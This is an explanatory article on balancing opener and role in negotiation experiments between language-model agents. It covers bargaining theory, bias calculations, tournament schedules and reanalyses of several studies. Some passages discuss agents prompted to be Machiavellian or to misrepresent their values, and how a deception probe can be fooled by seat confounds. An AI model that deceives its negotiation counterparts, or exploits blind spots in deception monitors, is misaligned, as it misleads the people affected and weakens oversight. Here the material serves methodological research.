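# Balancing who moves first and who plays which role in negotiation experiments with language-model agents

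## How turn order and role can distort a negotiation result

In negotiation experiments with language-model agents, two or more models take different sides of a bargain. Each agent receives a written brief with its own goals and private information, and the agents exchange messages until they reach a deal or run out of turns. Researchers use the results to rank models as negotiators and, increasingly, to collect examples of deception. But a model's score depends on its turn order and role as well as its skill, because one agent has to speak first and the sides are rarely equal. For example, a seller who knows her costs faces a different problem from a buyer who has to guess them.

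An early example is *Emergent Deception from Semi-Cooperative Negotiations*, which Elias, Liu and Wang entered in an October 2023 hackathon on multi-agent safety held by Apart Research, an AI-safety research organisation. *Emergent Deception* had GPT-4 agents play a game that Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) designed for training negotiation systems in *Deal or No Deal?* Two players divide five to seven items (books, hats and balls). Each player has private point values for the items, drawn at random and scaled so that the whole pool is worth 10 points to each player. Both get zero if they fail to agree, and nothing in the payoffs favours either seat.

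Elias and colleagues gave each agent one of four prompts: a baseline that added no particular attitude, a Machiavellian prompt to maximise its reward by any means, a prosocial prompt to seek a fair compromise, and a deceptive prompt noting that it could misrepresent its values. When both agents had the baseline prompt, the agent in the first seat earned 0.65 and the agent in the second earned 0.45. The table shows what each prompt earned against a baseline opponent. The averages in the last column are calculated from the published figures.

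| Prompt | Reward in first seat | Reward in second seat | Average of both seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Machiavellian | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Deceptive | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.595 |
| Prosocial | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

Elias and colleagues concluded that Machiavellian and deceptive agents earn more, especially when they go first. For the Machiavellian prompt, this holds only in the first seat, where it seems to raise the agent's earnings by 0.06. It seems to lower them by the same amount in the second seat, so the average effect is exactly zero, but an experiment that tested only the first seat would have reported a clear benefit. The prompt does hurt the opponent, whose average falls from 0.55 to 0.515. The deceptive prompt keeps an average gain of 0.045 over both seats. The seat alone makes a difference of 0.20, about three times as much as any change of prompt.

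Even these differences may be noise. The report gives no run counts or error bars. If rewards varied between negotiations with a standard deviation of 0.25, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would take roughly 140 runs per condition for a difference of 0.06 to reach two standard errors, which is a lot for a hackathon. The scaling is also unclear. Elias and colleagues describe their metrics as fractions of the maximum joint total, but 0.65 and 0.45 sum to 1.10, so the rewards may instead be fractions of each agent's own 10 points. The result is better read as a historical illustration of the problem than as an estimate of the effect of going first.

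### Runs, shares and seats

A negotiation run is one complete negotiation, from the initial briefs to a deal or a breakdown. An agent's outside option is what it gets if there is no deal (negotiation textbooks call it the BATNA, the best alternative to a negotiated agreement). Its surplus is its payoff from the deal minus its outside option. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's surplus share, for its negotiation tournament, as the agent's surplus divided by the two sides' combined surplus. If a seller would keep an item unless she gets at least $40, a buyer would pay up to $90, and they settle on $70, the seller's surplus is $30 and the buyer's is $20, so their shares are 0.6 and 0.4.

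If a negotiation ends without a deal, there is no surplus to divide, so each side's share is undefined. Researchers can average over agreements only, which measures how well an agent does when it reaches a deal, or score a breakdown as zero for both sides, which also reflects how often it fails to reach one. A first mover that demands nearly everything may have a very high average share among the deals it closes but a low one once failures are included.

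In self-play, a model negotiates with a separate copy of itself, and in cross-play it negotiates with a different model. An agent's seat consists of its role and whether it is the opener, the agent that sends the first message. A role is a position with its payoffs and private information, such as buyer or seller. Self-play measures the effect of a seat more cleanly, because any systematic difference between the two copies has to come from the seat. Ranking models requires cross-play. An ordered pairing fixes which model plays which role, so A selling to B and B selling to A are two ordered pairings. A cell is an ordered pairing with the opener specified, for example "A sells and opens".

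The agent that speaks first may not be the one that names the first price, since it can open with just a greeting and a question. This matters because the usual psychological explanation for an opening advantage is anchoring, in which the first number proposed pulls later numbers towards it. *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations* (Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) cites anchoring as a reason to control for who initiates the negotiation. In free conversation, though, anchoring would come from the first offer, so an experimenter who records only who spoke first can't test for it.

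Speaking first can also matter when agents aren't negotiating a price. In *CalBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents schedule meetings while protecting private information, first speakers scored 4.71 on a measure of excess privacy loss, against 3.78 for later speakers. Their scheduling costs were statistically indistinguishable, so first speakers gave away more information for no measurable benefit, which could easily become a disadvantage in a negotiation. *When Order Matters* (2026) reports an effect in the other direction for debates among one strong and two weaker models. The strong model had more influence on the group's answer when it spoke first than when it spoke last, and the answers were more accurate.

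An agent's name in the prompt may also affect the result. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that the agent called "Agent 1", which appeared first in the system prompt, leaned towards never cooperating. If a program always calls the opener "Agent 1", an apparent effect of opening could come from the label instead.

### Why moving first can pay

In 1982, Ariel Rubinstein published what is now economists' standard model of bargaining by alternating offers. Two players divide a sum of size 1. Player 1 proposes a split, and player 2 either accepts it or refuses and makes a counterproposal one round later. They keep alternating, with no limit on the number of rounds, until one accepts. Each player has a discount factor between 0 and 1 (d1 for player 1, d2 for player 2), and a share received one round later is worth only that fraction of the same share now. Both players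 know the rules and both discount factors.

The solution takes two lines. Let X be what player 1 gets when it proposes, and Y what player 2 gets when it proposes. Player 2 will accept any offer at least as good as waiting one round and then getting Y, so player 1 offers exactly that and keeps the rest: X = 1 − d2·Y. By the same reasoning Y = 1 − d1·X. Substituting the second equation into the first gives the opener's share:

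X = (1 − d2)/(1 − d1·d2)

With both discount factors at 0.9, the opener's share is 0.1/0.19, or 0.526. It is slightly more than half because the responder would lose some value by refusing and waiting a round, and the opener can keep that amount. When both players have the same discount factor d, the opener's share is 1/(1 + d), which is 0.667 for d = 0.5 and 0.503 for d = 0.99. The advantage shrinks as the players become more patient because a responder who loses little by waiting can credibly refuse any offer much worse than what it would get as the proposer.

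Unequal patience can easily outweigh the effect of moving first. If the opener's discount factor is 0.9 and the responder's is 0.95, the opener's share is only 0.345 and the responder's is 0.655. If the more patient player opened instead, its share would be 0.690. Moving first adds about 0.035 to its share, and most of its advantage comes from being able to wait.

Unlike this setting, most experiments with language models have a message limit. When agents know which turn is last, whoever makes the final offer can present it as an ultimatum. Elias and colleagues attribute the first agent's advantage to this kind of final-turn effect. Their explanation requires the first agent to also make the last proposal, which depends on the number of turns, but Elias and colleagues state no turn limit.

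In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) provide much better evidence. They had ten current models bargain in self-play over the price of a single good, with limits of two, four or six messages. They ran each of 15 cost-value pairs both with the seller opening and with the buyer opening. The final message could only be an acceptance or a rejection. When the limit was two messages and both sides knew the exact cost and value, GPT-5.1 sellers took 97.3% of the surplus when they opened and 0.4% when they responded. This is close to what theory predicts for an ultimatum, in which a purely self-interested responder accepts any positive amount.

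All three message limits are even, so the agent that opened also made the last possible offer (the fifth message of six, for instance). The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of speaking first from that of offering last, though it does separate order from role. An odd message limit would separate them, because the responder would then make the last offer.

### How large the bias gets

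A simple formula shows what an uneven schedule does to a comparison of models A and B:

A's share = 0.5 + a + f·x + r·z

Here x is +1 in a run that A opens and −1 in a run that B opens, and z is +1 when A sells and −1 when A buys. A's real advantage as a negotiator is a, the effect of opening is f, and the effect of selling is r. Because the two values of x, like those of z, differ by 2, the difference between two seats is twice the coefficient. For example, with r = 0.10 and everything else equal, a model gets 0.60 as seller and 0.40 as buyer.

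Averaged over many runs, the seat terms vanish only if x and z each average zero. Take two equally good models, so a = 0, with f = −0.04 (opening hurts a little) and r = 0.10. In ten runs A opens seven times and sells eight times. The average of x is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4 and the average of z is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. A's expected share is then

0.5 + 0 + (−0.04)(0.4) + (0.10)(0.6) = 0.5 − 0.016 + 0.060 = 0.544.

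B appears to earn 0.456, and a leaderboard would show a gap of 0.088 between two equally skilled models. The two imbalances partly cancel here. If A had opened three runs instead of seven, its share would have been 0.576. A thousand runs in the same proportions would still give A 0.544, with a narrower confidence interval around the wrong value.

Self-play results help show how realistic such coefficients are. In self-play a is zero, so the seller's share is 0.5 + r + f when it opens and 0.5 + r − f when it responds. Half the difference between these shares is f, and their average minus 0.5 is r. The calculation below applies this to the shares that Erdogan and colleagues report among completed deals. "Coarse" information means that the agents learned only whether a mutually beneficial price existed.

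| Model and setting | Seller opens | Seller responds | f | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, 2 messages, coarse | 68.8% | 27.4% | 0.21 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.1, 2 messages, full | 97.3% | 0.4% | 0.48 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5.1, 6 messages, full | 74.5% | 32.6% | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Grok 4.7, 6 messages, full | 98.7% | 17.4% | 0.41 | 0.08 |

The opener effects are several times larger than anything in the worked example, and the role effects are small. These are selected results from a stylised game in which messages are mostly prices, and the shares exclude breakdowns, so it would be a mistake to apply the numbers to a free-form salary negotiation. Erdogan and colleagues note that their confidence intervals reflect variation across markets, not across repeated runs of the same market. Still, with f at 0.41, opening six runs out of ten instead of five shifts a model's apparent share by 0.08.

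The formula assumes that seat effects are the same for every model and simply add up. The table suggests otherwise, since f at six messages is about twice as large for Grok 4.7 as for GPT-5.1. The Machiavellian prompt from the hackathon is a clearer example. In the published averages, it raises the reward of the agent using it in one seat and lowers it by the same amount in the other. The balanced average of zero is correct, but it hides these opposite effects, so results should also be reported separately for each seat.

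### When the seller always opens

Many experiments let the same role open every time. Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, had two instances of Gemini 1.0 Ultra bargain over a price, and the seller always made the first offer. In the formula this means that x equals z in every run, and the equation collapses to

A's share = 0.5 + a + (f + r)·z.

If A sells in half the runs, z averages zero and A's average share is 0.5 + a, so swapping roles still gives a fair comparison of the two models. With the numbers from the worked example, A gets 0.56 as seller and 0.44 as buyer, which averages to 0.50, as it should for equal models. (The comparison is fair for negotiations that sellers open. A model that is unusually good at opening as a buyer never gets to show it.)

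These runs don't determine how the 0.06 splits between f and r. It could be f = −0.04 and r = 0.10, f = 0.06 and r = 0, or any other pair with the same sum. Statisticians call this aliasing, which means that two factors always change together, so their effects can't be separated. If the first pair is correct, a researcher who attributed the sellers' lead to the first move would get even the sign of f wrong. Adding runs in which the buyer opens solves the problem, because those runs measure r − f. For the first pair this difference is 0.14, and combining it with the sum of 0.06 gives both coefficients.

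Deng and colleagues' results have this ambiguity. Their measure, the normalised price bias, is the seller's surplus share minus 0.5, which in self-play equals f + r. When both agents knew the cost and the value, the bias averaged 0.13 with prompts that told the agents to be patient and 0.28 with prompts that told them they were busy and wanted to close quickly. Deng and colleagues attributed the bias to moving first and used Rubinstein's formula to infer discount factors of 0.59 and 0.28. Those factors are wrong if part of the bias came from the seller role. For example, if 0.05 of the patient agents' 0.13 were a role effect, the implied discount factor would rise from 0.59 to 0.72.

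There is decent evidence that the first move accounts for at least part of the bias. The bias grew when agents were impatient, as the theory predicts, and a pure role effect would not obviously explain that. But the "busy" prompt also told agents to accept a somewhat worse price, and buyers may have followed that instruction more closely than sellers did. Runs in which the buyer opened would have tested the first-move effect more directly.

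When the same role always moves first, an experiment can't separate the effect of role from the effect of turn order, but it can still compare models that play the same role. In the buy-sell game of *The Language of Bargaining* (2026), the seller is also player 1. In the English games, GPT-4o had a seller advantage of 19.1 to 20.0, and GPT-3.5 had one of 0.2 to 0.9. Both models sold as player 1, so neither turn order nor role can explain the gap, provided that the two models faced comparable buyers.

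Aliasing also causes problems in research on deception. Researchers often study deception with a probe, a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict a message's label, such as "deceptive" or "honest", from the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it reads and writes. Suppose a researcher always put the agent prompted to deceive in the first seat and the honest agent in the second. The probe could then score perfectly by detecting which agent opened, without learning anything about deception. The same can happen with roles, for instance when only the seller of a used car has a secret worth lying about. Averaging over balanced seats cancels the seat effect in a ranking, but it can't correct a probe whose deceptive examples all come from one seat.

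### Counterbalancing, randomisation and adjustment

Counterbalancing means scheduling runs so that each model opens, and plays each role, equally often. For two models, the full version has four cells: A sells and opens, A sells and B opens, A buys and opens, A buys and B opens. With equal numbers of runs in each, x and z both average exactly zero and are uncorrelated, so the comparison of models is fair and f and r can be estimated separately. Davidson and colleagues did this early on, having each agent play both sides and both starting positions and then averaging the outcomes. The main advantage is that models can be compared without estimating f or r. The drawback is that the balance can be lost in practice. If negotiations break down more often when A buys, and the analysis drops the breakdowns, the cells no longer contain equal numbers of usable runs.

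Randomisation assigns the opener and the roles by a coin toss before each run. This removes bias on average across all possible schedules, but the schedule actually drawn can still be unbalanced. In ten runs, fair tosses produce an even split only 25% of the time, and a split of seven to three or worse 34% of the time. With r = 0.10, chance imbalance in roles moves A's average share by about 0.03 in a typical ten-run experiment and by about 0.003 in a thousand runs. Randomisation is therefore adequate for large experiments but inefficient for small ones, where a fixed schedule achieves balance without extra runs. It is still the better method for factors that nobody thought to balance, such as the time of day at which a provider's servers handle the request. It is sensible to combine the two methods by fixing the number of runs per cell and randomising their order.

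Statistical adjustment corrects for an uneven schedule afterwards by fitting a, f and r together. In the worked example, it would add back 0.016 and subtract 0.060, which turns 0.544 into the correct 0.500. It can't fix aliasing, because no regression can separate f from r if the seller always opened. It also depends on the assumptions of the model used. Suppose an analyst uses a single f of 0.31 for every model, midway between the values for GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.7 at six messages, and GPT-5.1 opened seven runs out of ten. Its true f is 0.21, so the correction takes 0.04 too much off its share. With a balanced schedule, the same mistake about f would not have changed the share, which is a good reason to balance first and adjust only for what remains. Zhu and colleagues do both, balancing roles and openers in the schedule and including terms for first speaker and role in the ranking model.

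## A supply-chain experiment that runs every combination of opener and role

A large experiment on wholesale contracts shows how much full counterbalancing can achieve and which problems it leaves unsolved. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had language models play a seller that makes a product for $30 a unit and a buyer that resells it to consumers for $60. They must agree on a quantity and a total payment. The buyer knows whether demand will be high (80 units on average) or low (40 units), while the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. The agents take turns proposing contracts, with free-text messages alongside, for up to ten rounds, so the opener always makes the first offer. If they fail to agree, both get nothing.

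An extra unit costs $30 to make and brings in $60 if it sells, so it's worth ordering if the chance of selling it is above one half. The best order is therefore the average demand, which is 80 units when demand is high and 40 when it is low. The two sides then have about $2,161 to divide when demand is high and $961 when it is low.

### How the runs add up

Liang and Xu used a full factorial design, running every combination of their conditions. Demand was high or low, the buyer or the seller opened, and the agents had one of four pairs of discount factors, which both saw in their prompts. With the buyer's factor first, the pairs were (0.9, 0.9), (0.7, 0.9), (0.4, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.4). This makes 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 cells. Each model played against itself 15 times per cell, for 240 runs. Liang and Xu tested three models each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, for a total of 9 × 240 = 2,160 runs.

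The cross-play runs used each company's flagship model: GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The three models form three pairs, and each pair has two ordered pairings. Each ordered pairing went through all 16 cells 15 times, which adds 3 × 2 × 16 × 15 = 1,440 runs. Each pair has 120 runs for each of the four combinations of seller and opener.

Crossing the factors lets every run contribute to the estimate for every factor. All 2,160 self-play runs help measure the effect of the opener, with each side opening 1,080 of them, and the same runs also measure the effects of demand and patience. Estimates for single cells are much less precise. If shares within a cell have a standard deviation of 0.3, the mean of 15 runs has a standard error of about 0.08, so the design is good for averages over many cells but poor for claims about one model in one condition.

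### The opener makes little difference on average

The table shows the self-play results. Efficiency is the surplus the agents created as a percentage of the maximum, with failed negotiations counted as zero.

| Outcome | Buyer opens | Seller opens |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 98.4% | 99.4% |
| Rounds to agreement | 2.97 | 2.99 |
| Efficiency | 94.8% | 96.1% |
| Buyer's share of surplus | 54.1% | 52.8% |

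The agreement rates correspond to 17 failures when the buyer opened and 7 when the seller did, a difference that isn't significant at the 5% level. The efficiency gap is significant, but most of it comes from one weak model, GPT-4o-mini. With low-demand buyers, that model reached only 72.6% efficiency when the buyer opened and at least 90.5% when the seller opened. That combination makes up one run in 18, so it contributes at least 1.0 points of the 1.3-point gap.

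In the notation of the earlier formula, the shares imply an opener effect f below 0.01 and a selling effect r of about −0.03. The published standard deviations give the 1.3-point gap in the buyer's share a standard error of roughly 1.5 points, if one treats all runs as independent. The data are therefore compatible with no opener effect at all, and also, just about, with a gap of 4 points. (Comparing runs within the same model and patience setting would be more precise.)

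This is very different from the opener effects of 0.21 to 0.48 that follow from Erdogan and colleagues' results. The deadline is probably the main reason. In those short games, the opener also made the last possible offer. Liang and Xu's agents had ten rounds and usually needed about three, and the responder would have made the tenth offer. Only 24 of the 2,160 negotiations ran out of rounds, so agents rarely came close to a final take-it-or-leave-it offer.

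The prompts may also have affected the result, because both agents' prompts included the statement that the proposer gets more of the surplus than the responder. This could have encouraged openers to demand more, but it could also have encouraged responders to refuse, since an agent that refuses becomes the next proposer. Either way, the experiment measures the effect of opening among agents that had been told proposers get more.

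### Why patience explains 90% of the explained variation

Liang and Xu also estimated how much of the variation in outcomes comes from each factor. They fitted a regression to the 1,998 agreements in which neither side lost money, then used a Shapley decomposition to divide its R², the fraction of the variance the regression explains, among the factors. This method adds the factors in every possible order and averages the increase in R² from each. For the buyer's share, patience contributes 0.138, the model's capability tier 0.013, the level of demand 0.003 and the opener 0.000, for a total of 0.154. Patience accounts for 90% of the explained variation, but the explained variation is only 15% of the total.

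The 90% depends heavily on which patience levels the experimenters chose. Averaged over all nine models, the buyer's share was 51.5% with discount factors of (0.9, 0.9), 51.3% with (0.7, 0.9), 40.2% with (0.4, 0.9) and 70.9% with (0.9, 0.4). With only the first two pairs, patience would have explained almost none of the variance. With only the last two, it would have explained about 17% of the total variance, compared with about 10% for all four pairs. These percentages are calculated from the published averages, which seem to include the loss-making agreements, and that would explain why 10% is lower than the regression's 13.8%. Experimenters can make the difference in patience as large as they like, but they can't do the same with the opener, so ranking the two by explained variance is not very informative.

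The 90% figure also depends on which factors the regression includes. It includes a model's tier (flagship, middle or baseline) but not which model it is. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max are both flagships, but their buyers took 37.9% and 91.4% in self-play. On the published averages, the identity of the model accounts for about 20% of the variance in the buyer's share, twice as much as patience does in the same data. If the regression included model identity, patience would make up roughly a third of the explained variation. The 90% is correct for the four chosen factors, but it's a poor basis for Liang and Xu's claim that patience is the strongest single driver of who gets what.

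### Reversing the roles between providers

In cross-play, the difference between a pair's two ordered pairings measures the models' relative strength. Each ordered pairing has equal numbers of runs with each opener, so the opener term drops out. The buyer's share is then 0.5 + a − r when A buys and 0.5 − a − r when B buys. These two shares differ by 2a and average 0.5 − r. The last two columns of the table show the resulting values of a, for the stronger model, and r.

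| Pair | Buyer's share | Buyer's share with roles reversed | Swing in points | Stronger model and its a | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro | 54.3% (Gemini buys) | 43.0% (GPT buys) | 11.3 | Gemini, 0.06 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.2, Qwen3-Max | 59.1% (Qwen buys) | 66.4% (GPT buys) | 7.3 | GPT, 0.04 | −0.13 |
| Gemini-3-Pro, Qwen3-Max | 61.2% (Qwen buys) | 79.0% (Gemini buys) | 17.8 | Gemini, 0.09 | −0.20 |

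Qwen3-Max took about 60% of the surplus against each opponent when it was the buyer. As the seller, it took 33.6% against GPT-5.2 and 21.0% against Gemini-3-Pro. Its average over both roles was 46% against GPT-5.2 and 41% against Gemini-3-Pro, so it lost to both. An experiment that always made it the buyer would have ranked it first.

The selling effect r ranges from slightly positive to −0.20, so an analyst can't estimate it from one pair of models and subtract it from the results of another. This is a practical reason to run both directions of every pair.

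Averaged over its two opponents, Gemini-3-Pro took 66.7% as buyer and 47.9% as seller, the highest figure in each role. These averages don't establish that it is the best buyer or the best seller, because the three models faced different opponents. Half of Gemini's purchases were from Qwen, by far the weakest seller, and Qwen never bought from itself in cross-play. When buying from GPT-5.2, Qwen took 59.1% and Gemini took 54.3%. When selling to Qwen, GPT-5.2 kept 40.9% and Gemini kept 38.8%. These differences are small enough that they could be noise. Gemini's overall lead is more secure because it came out ahead of each opponent when both roles are combined, and that comparison doesn't depend on which other models were in the tournament.

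### What a self-play share measures

In self-play, buyers took an average of 70% of the surplus with Alibaba's Qwen models, 50% with Google's and 40% with OpenAI's. A model playing itself always averages exactly half the surplus across the two roles, so these figures don't rank the models as negotiators. For example, Qwen3-Max took 91.4% as the buyer, which left it 8.6% as the seller.

It helps to give each model two strengths, b for buying and s for selling:

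buyer's share = 0.5 + b (of the buyer's model) − s (of the seller's model)

When a model plays itself, the result depends only on the gap between its own b and s, so a model that is excellent in both roles and one that is very poor in both would each score 50%. Gemini-3-Pro, for example, beat both of its rivals, but its buyers took an unremarkable 53.9% in self-play.

Cross-play results can predict self-play results. Fitting this equation to the six cross-play shares in the table gives predicted self-play buyer shares of 41% for GPT-5.2 (actual 37.9%), 56% for Gemini-3-Pro (actual 53.9%) and 84% for Qwen3-Max (actual 91.4%), which is fairly close for such a simple model. The fit suggests that Qwen3-Max looks extreme in self-play mainly because it is a good buyer and a very weak seller. Self-play results cannot predict cross-play results, because no number of self-play runs can determine which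 of two models would win.

The equation is only an approximation. Liang and Xu ran another 480 negotiations between GPT-5.2 and the less capable GPT-5-mini, with each model playing both roles. Together with the two self-play results, these cover every combination of buyer and seller. GPT-5.2 did better in both roles, but its advantage as a buyer depended on the seller. Replacing a GPT-5-mini buyer with GPT-5.2 raised the buyer's share by 2.7 points when GPT-5.2 was selling and by 10.4 points when GPT-5-mini was selling.

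Self-play shares also depend on the set-up. When Liang and Xu doubled the retail price to $120, the average share of OpenAI's buyers rose from 39.9% to 52.7%. When the agents could exchange only numerical offers, the share of GPT-4o-mini buyers rose from 39.8% to 64.1%. A statement such as "OpenAI's models favour the seller" is therefore true of the original prompts and prices but may not hold in another negotiation.

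### The buyer always knows more

In all of these runs the buyer knows the demand and the seller doesn't, so the effect of role can't be separated from the effect of private information. Switching between high and low demand doesn't separate them, because the buyer is still the only one who knows the demand.

The estimate of r also reflects other differences between the roles. The seller's profit is the payment minus $30 per unit, while the buyer has to work out expected revenue under uncertain demand. Buyers accepted loss-making contracts in 5.1% of self-play agreements and sellers in 1.4%, which fits the idea that the buyer has the harder calculation. The prompts differ too, since the buyer reads that it has a private advantage and the seller reads that it has an information disadvantage.

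Role reversal still allows a fair comparison of two models, but the result is hard to explain. Qwen3-Max may be a weak seller, or it may be weak whenever its opponent knows something that it doesn't. These explanations imply different results in a negotiation where the seller knows more than the buyer, such as the sale of a used car, and the experiment can't distinguish between them.

The simplest remedy would be to add runs in which both sides know the demand. The roles would stay the same, so any change in the buyer's share would come from the information. Erdogan and colleagues did something similar in their single-good game. They always gave both roles the same level of information, which ranged from knowing only their own cost or value to knowing both, so neither role was consistently better informed.

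A more complete design would also include runs in which only the seller has a secret. Davis and Hyndman (2021), in *Private Information and Dynamic Bargaining in Supply Chains*, studied human participants in a supply chain where the supplier's production cost could be private. A version with language models would show whether Qwen still has trouble selling when it is the informed party. These runs would not exactly mirror those in which only the buyer has a secret, because a secret about costs differs from one about demand.

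### Two openers, two games

Changing the opener also changes the game, because only the buyer knows its demand. Feng, Lai and Lu (2015) analysed the underlying game in *Dynamic Bargaining in a Supply Chain with Asymmetric Demand Information*. A seller that opens can screen by offering a contract that one type of buyer would accept and the other would refuse, then learning from the answer. A buyer that opens can signal, because the quantity it proposes is evidence of its demand.

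A high-demand buyer may want to hide its type. Suppose the buyer opens, with discount factors of 0.4 for the buyer and 0.9 for the seller. Rubinstein's formula gives the buyer 15.6% of the surplus, or $338 if demand is high. If it posed as a low-demand buyer and ordered 40 units on that buyer's terms, it would get $389, which is the low-demand buyer's $150 plus about $239 in extra revenue, because it would be almost certain to sell all 40. A low-demand buyer therefore has to order slightly fewer than 40 units to make the contract unattractive to a high-demand buyer. If both discount factors are 0.9, a high-demand buyer would get $1,137 by being honest and only $745 by pretending, so a low-demand buyer can order 40.

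Liang and Xu compare the models with an equilibrium benchmark, which describes how fully rational agents would play. When the buyer opens, both high-demand and low-demand buyers reveal their demand and settle in round 1. When the seller opens, a high-demand buyer accepts in round 1, while a low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer, which the seller accepts in round 2. The benchmark therefore averages 1.00 rounds when the buyer opens and 1.50 when the seller opens. The main comparison, 2.98 rounds for the models against 1.25 for the benchmark, averages over both openers.

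The models took almost exactly the same time with either opener, but relative to the benchmark they were 1.97 rounds too slow when the buyer opened and 1.49 rounds too slow when the seller did. Averaging over the two openers hides this difference. The benchmark for the buyer's share is about 47% when the buyer opens and 43% when the seller opens, a gap of 4 points, compared with 1.3 points for the models. These comparisons call for some caution because Feng and colleagues solved only the game in which the seller opens. Liang and Xu derived the benchmark for the game in which the buyer opens themselves, and they show that it is an equilibrium but not that it is the only one.

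The agents' offers confirm that these are different games. Buyers that opened proposed 77.8 units on average when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low, which largely reveals their type. Sellers that opened proposed 60.5 units on average, a compromise that suits neither type. The correlation between the opening quantity and the final quantity was 0.91 when the buyer opened and 0.16 when the seller did. Most of the buyers' apparent anchoring arises because an informed opener already knows roughly what the final quantity should be. Among high-demand negotiations alone, the correlation was 0.35 when the buyer opened and 0.44 when the seller did, and among low-demand ones it was 0.31 and 0.27.

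Pooling the high-demand and low-demand games hides the effect of opening, which is clearest in the prices. High-demand buyers paid an average of $42.89 a unit when they opened and $41.80 when the seller did. Low-demand buyers paid $40.32 when they opened and $42.27 when the seller did. Opening cost a high-demand buyer about $1.09 a unit and saved a low-demand buyer $1.95, as one would expect if opening reveals demand. Each difference is worth about $80 per contract, or roughly 4% of the surplus when demand is high and 8% when it is low. The high-demand difference is borderline significant, and the low-demand difference is clearly significant. They largely cancel when the shares from both games are pooled, which helps to explain why the opener appears to account for 0.000 of the variance.

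The best prompt also depends on who opens. Liang and Xu varied the discount factor they announced for the buyer, but kept the seller's at 0.9 and discounted the buyer's profits at the true factor of 0.9. When the buyer opened, low-demand buyers earned most with an announced factor of 0.9. When the seller opened, both types of buyer earned most with 0.7.

Averaging equally over who opens is still a fair way to compare two models, provided that each model plays both roles in both games. The average measures performance on an equal mix of signalling and screening. A company whose purchasing agent always makes the first offer faces only the signalling game, so it should use the results from runs in which the buyer opened.

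## Scheduling a two-party tournament with an odd number of runs

Liang and Xu ran 15 negotiations in every cell, so each opener got the same number of runs. A smaller budget can make that impossible. Suppose a researcher can afford three runs per ordered pairing, or six per pair of models. Each ordered pairing contains two cells, one for each opener, and three runs don't divide evenly between them. (In PieArena, Zhu and colleagues avoid the problem with six runs per ordered pairing, three for each opener.)

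### Why one imbalance has to remain

Model A sells to model B in three runs and buys from B in three. Let s be the number of runs in which A moves first as the seller, and t the number in which it moves first as the buyer.

| | A opens | B opens |
|---|---|---|
| A sells | s | 3 − s |
| A buys | t | 3 − t |

A opens s of the three runs in which it sells and t of the three in which B sells, so the two models open equally often if s + t = 3. The seller opens s + (3 − t) of the six runs, so the two roles open equally often if s = t. Both conditions hold only at s = t = 1.5, which is impossible because s and t are whole numbers. For the same reason, no odd number of runs per ordered pairing can meet both conditions, while an even number m works with s = t = m/2.

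The researcher therefore has to choose which condition to satisfy:

| Schedule | s | t | A opens | Sellers open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-balanced | 2 | 1 | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Role-balanced | 2 | 2 | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

Each schedule has a mirror image. Buyers open four runs when s = 1 and t = 2, and B opens four when s = t = 1.

Under the model-balanced schedule, A occupies each seat as often as B does. Each model sells and opens twice, sells and responds once, buys and opens once, and buys and responds twice. The comparison between them is therefore fair even if opening helps sellers more than it helps buyers. The drawback is that the estimated selling effect includes part of the opener effect. In the notation of the earlier formula, half the gap between A's average share as seller and as buyer should equal r, but here it equals r + f/3.

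The role-balanced schedule makes that half-gap exactly r, but A's average share becomes 0.5 + a + f/3. Erdogan and colleagues' results imply an f of 0.21 for GPT-5.1, so A would gain 0.07 from the schedule alone. The effect is much smaller in other settings. Zhu and colleagues estimate the effect on a logistic scale, and for evenly matched models their figures convert to an f of about −0.04 in a scenario with a single price to settle. In their multi-issue scenarios, with extra planning prompts, f is about 0.01 and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

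Neither schedule causes aliasing, because all four cells contain at least one run. If the effects simply add up, averaging the four cell means with equal weights removes either bias. Equal weighting raises the variance of A's average by 12.5%, since a cell with one run counts as much as a cell with two, and it makes the result depend heavily on the two negotiations that are the only runs in their cells.

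### Cancelling the extra openings across pairs

A researcher who wants a clean estimate of the selling effect from every pair can choose the role-balanced schedule. Under this schedule, one model in each pair, the main opener, opens four runs and the other opens two. The researcher can arrange the pairs so that these extra openings cancel out over the whole tournament.

With 13 models, each model has 12 opponents and plays 72 runs. If it is the main opener in six pairs and its opponents are in the other six, it opens 6 × 4 + 6 × 2 = 36 runs, exactly half. Such a schedule can be built by placing the models in a circle and making each one the main opener against the next six clockwise. For any two models, the clockwise distance is one to six steps from one of them and seven to twelve from the other, so every pair gets exactly one main opener. The schedule adds f/3 to a model's share in six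 pairs and subtracts f/3 in the other six.

This can't work with an even number of models if every pair uses the role-balanced schedule. Let n be the number of models, and suppose that one of them is the main opener in k of its n − 1 pairs. It opens

4k + 2(n − 1 − k) = 2k + 2(n − 1)

runs, while half of its runs would be 3(n − 1). The difference is 2k − (n − 1). Since 2k is even and n − 1 is odd, the difference is odd and can't be zero, so every model is off balance by at least one run. With 12 models, each plays 66 runs, and the best possible schedule has six models opening 34 runs and six opening 32.

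Sports leagues have the same parity problem with home games. Each pair of teams in Hungary's 12-team top football division meets three times, so six teams play 17 home games and six play 16 (Csató, Fűrész and Havran, 2026, *On the fairness of single round-robin tournaments*).

An experimenter can solve this by dividing the 12 models into six separate pairs, then using the model-balanced schedule for those pairs and the other schedule for the rest. Each model then has ten other opponents and can be the main opener against five of them, so it opens 3 + 5 × 4 + 5 × 2 = 33 of its 66 runs. Sellers should open four runs in three of the six pairs, and buyers should open four in the other three.

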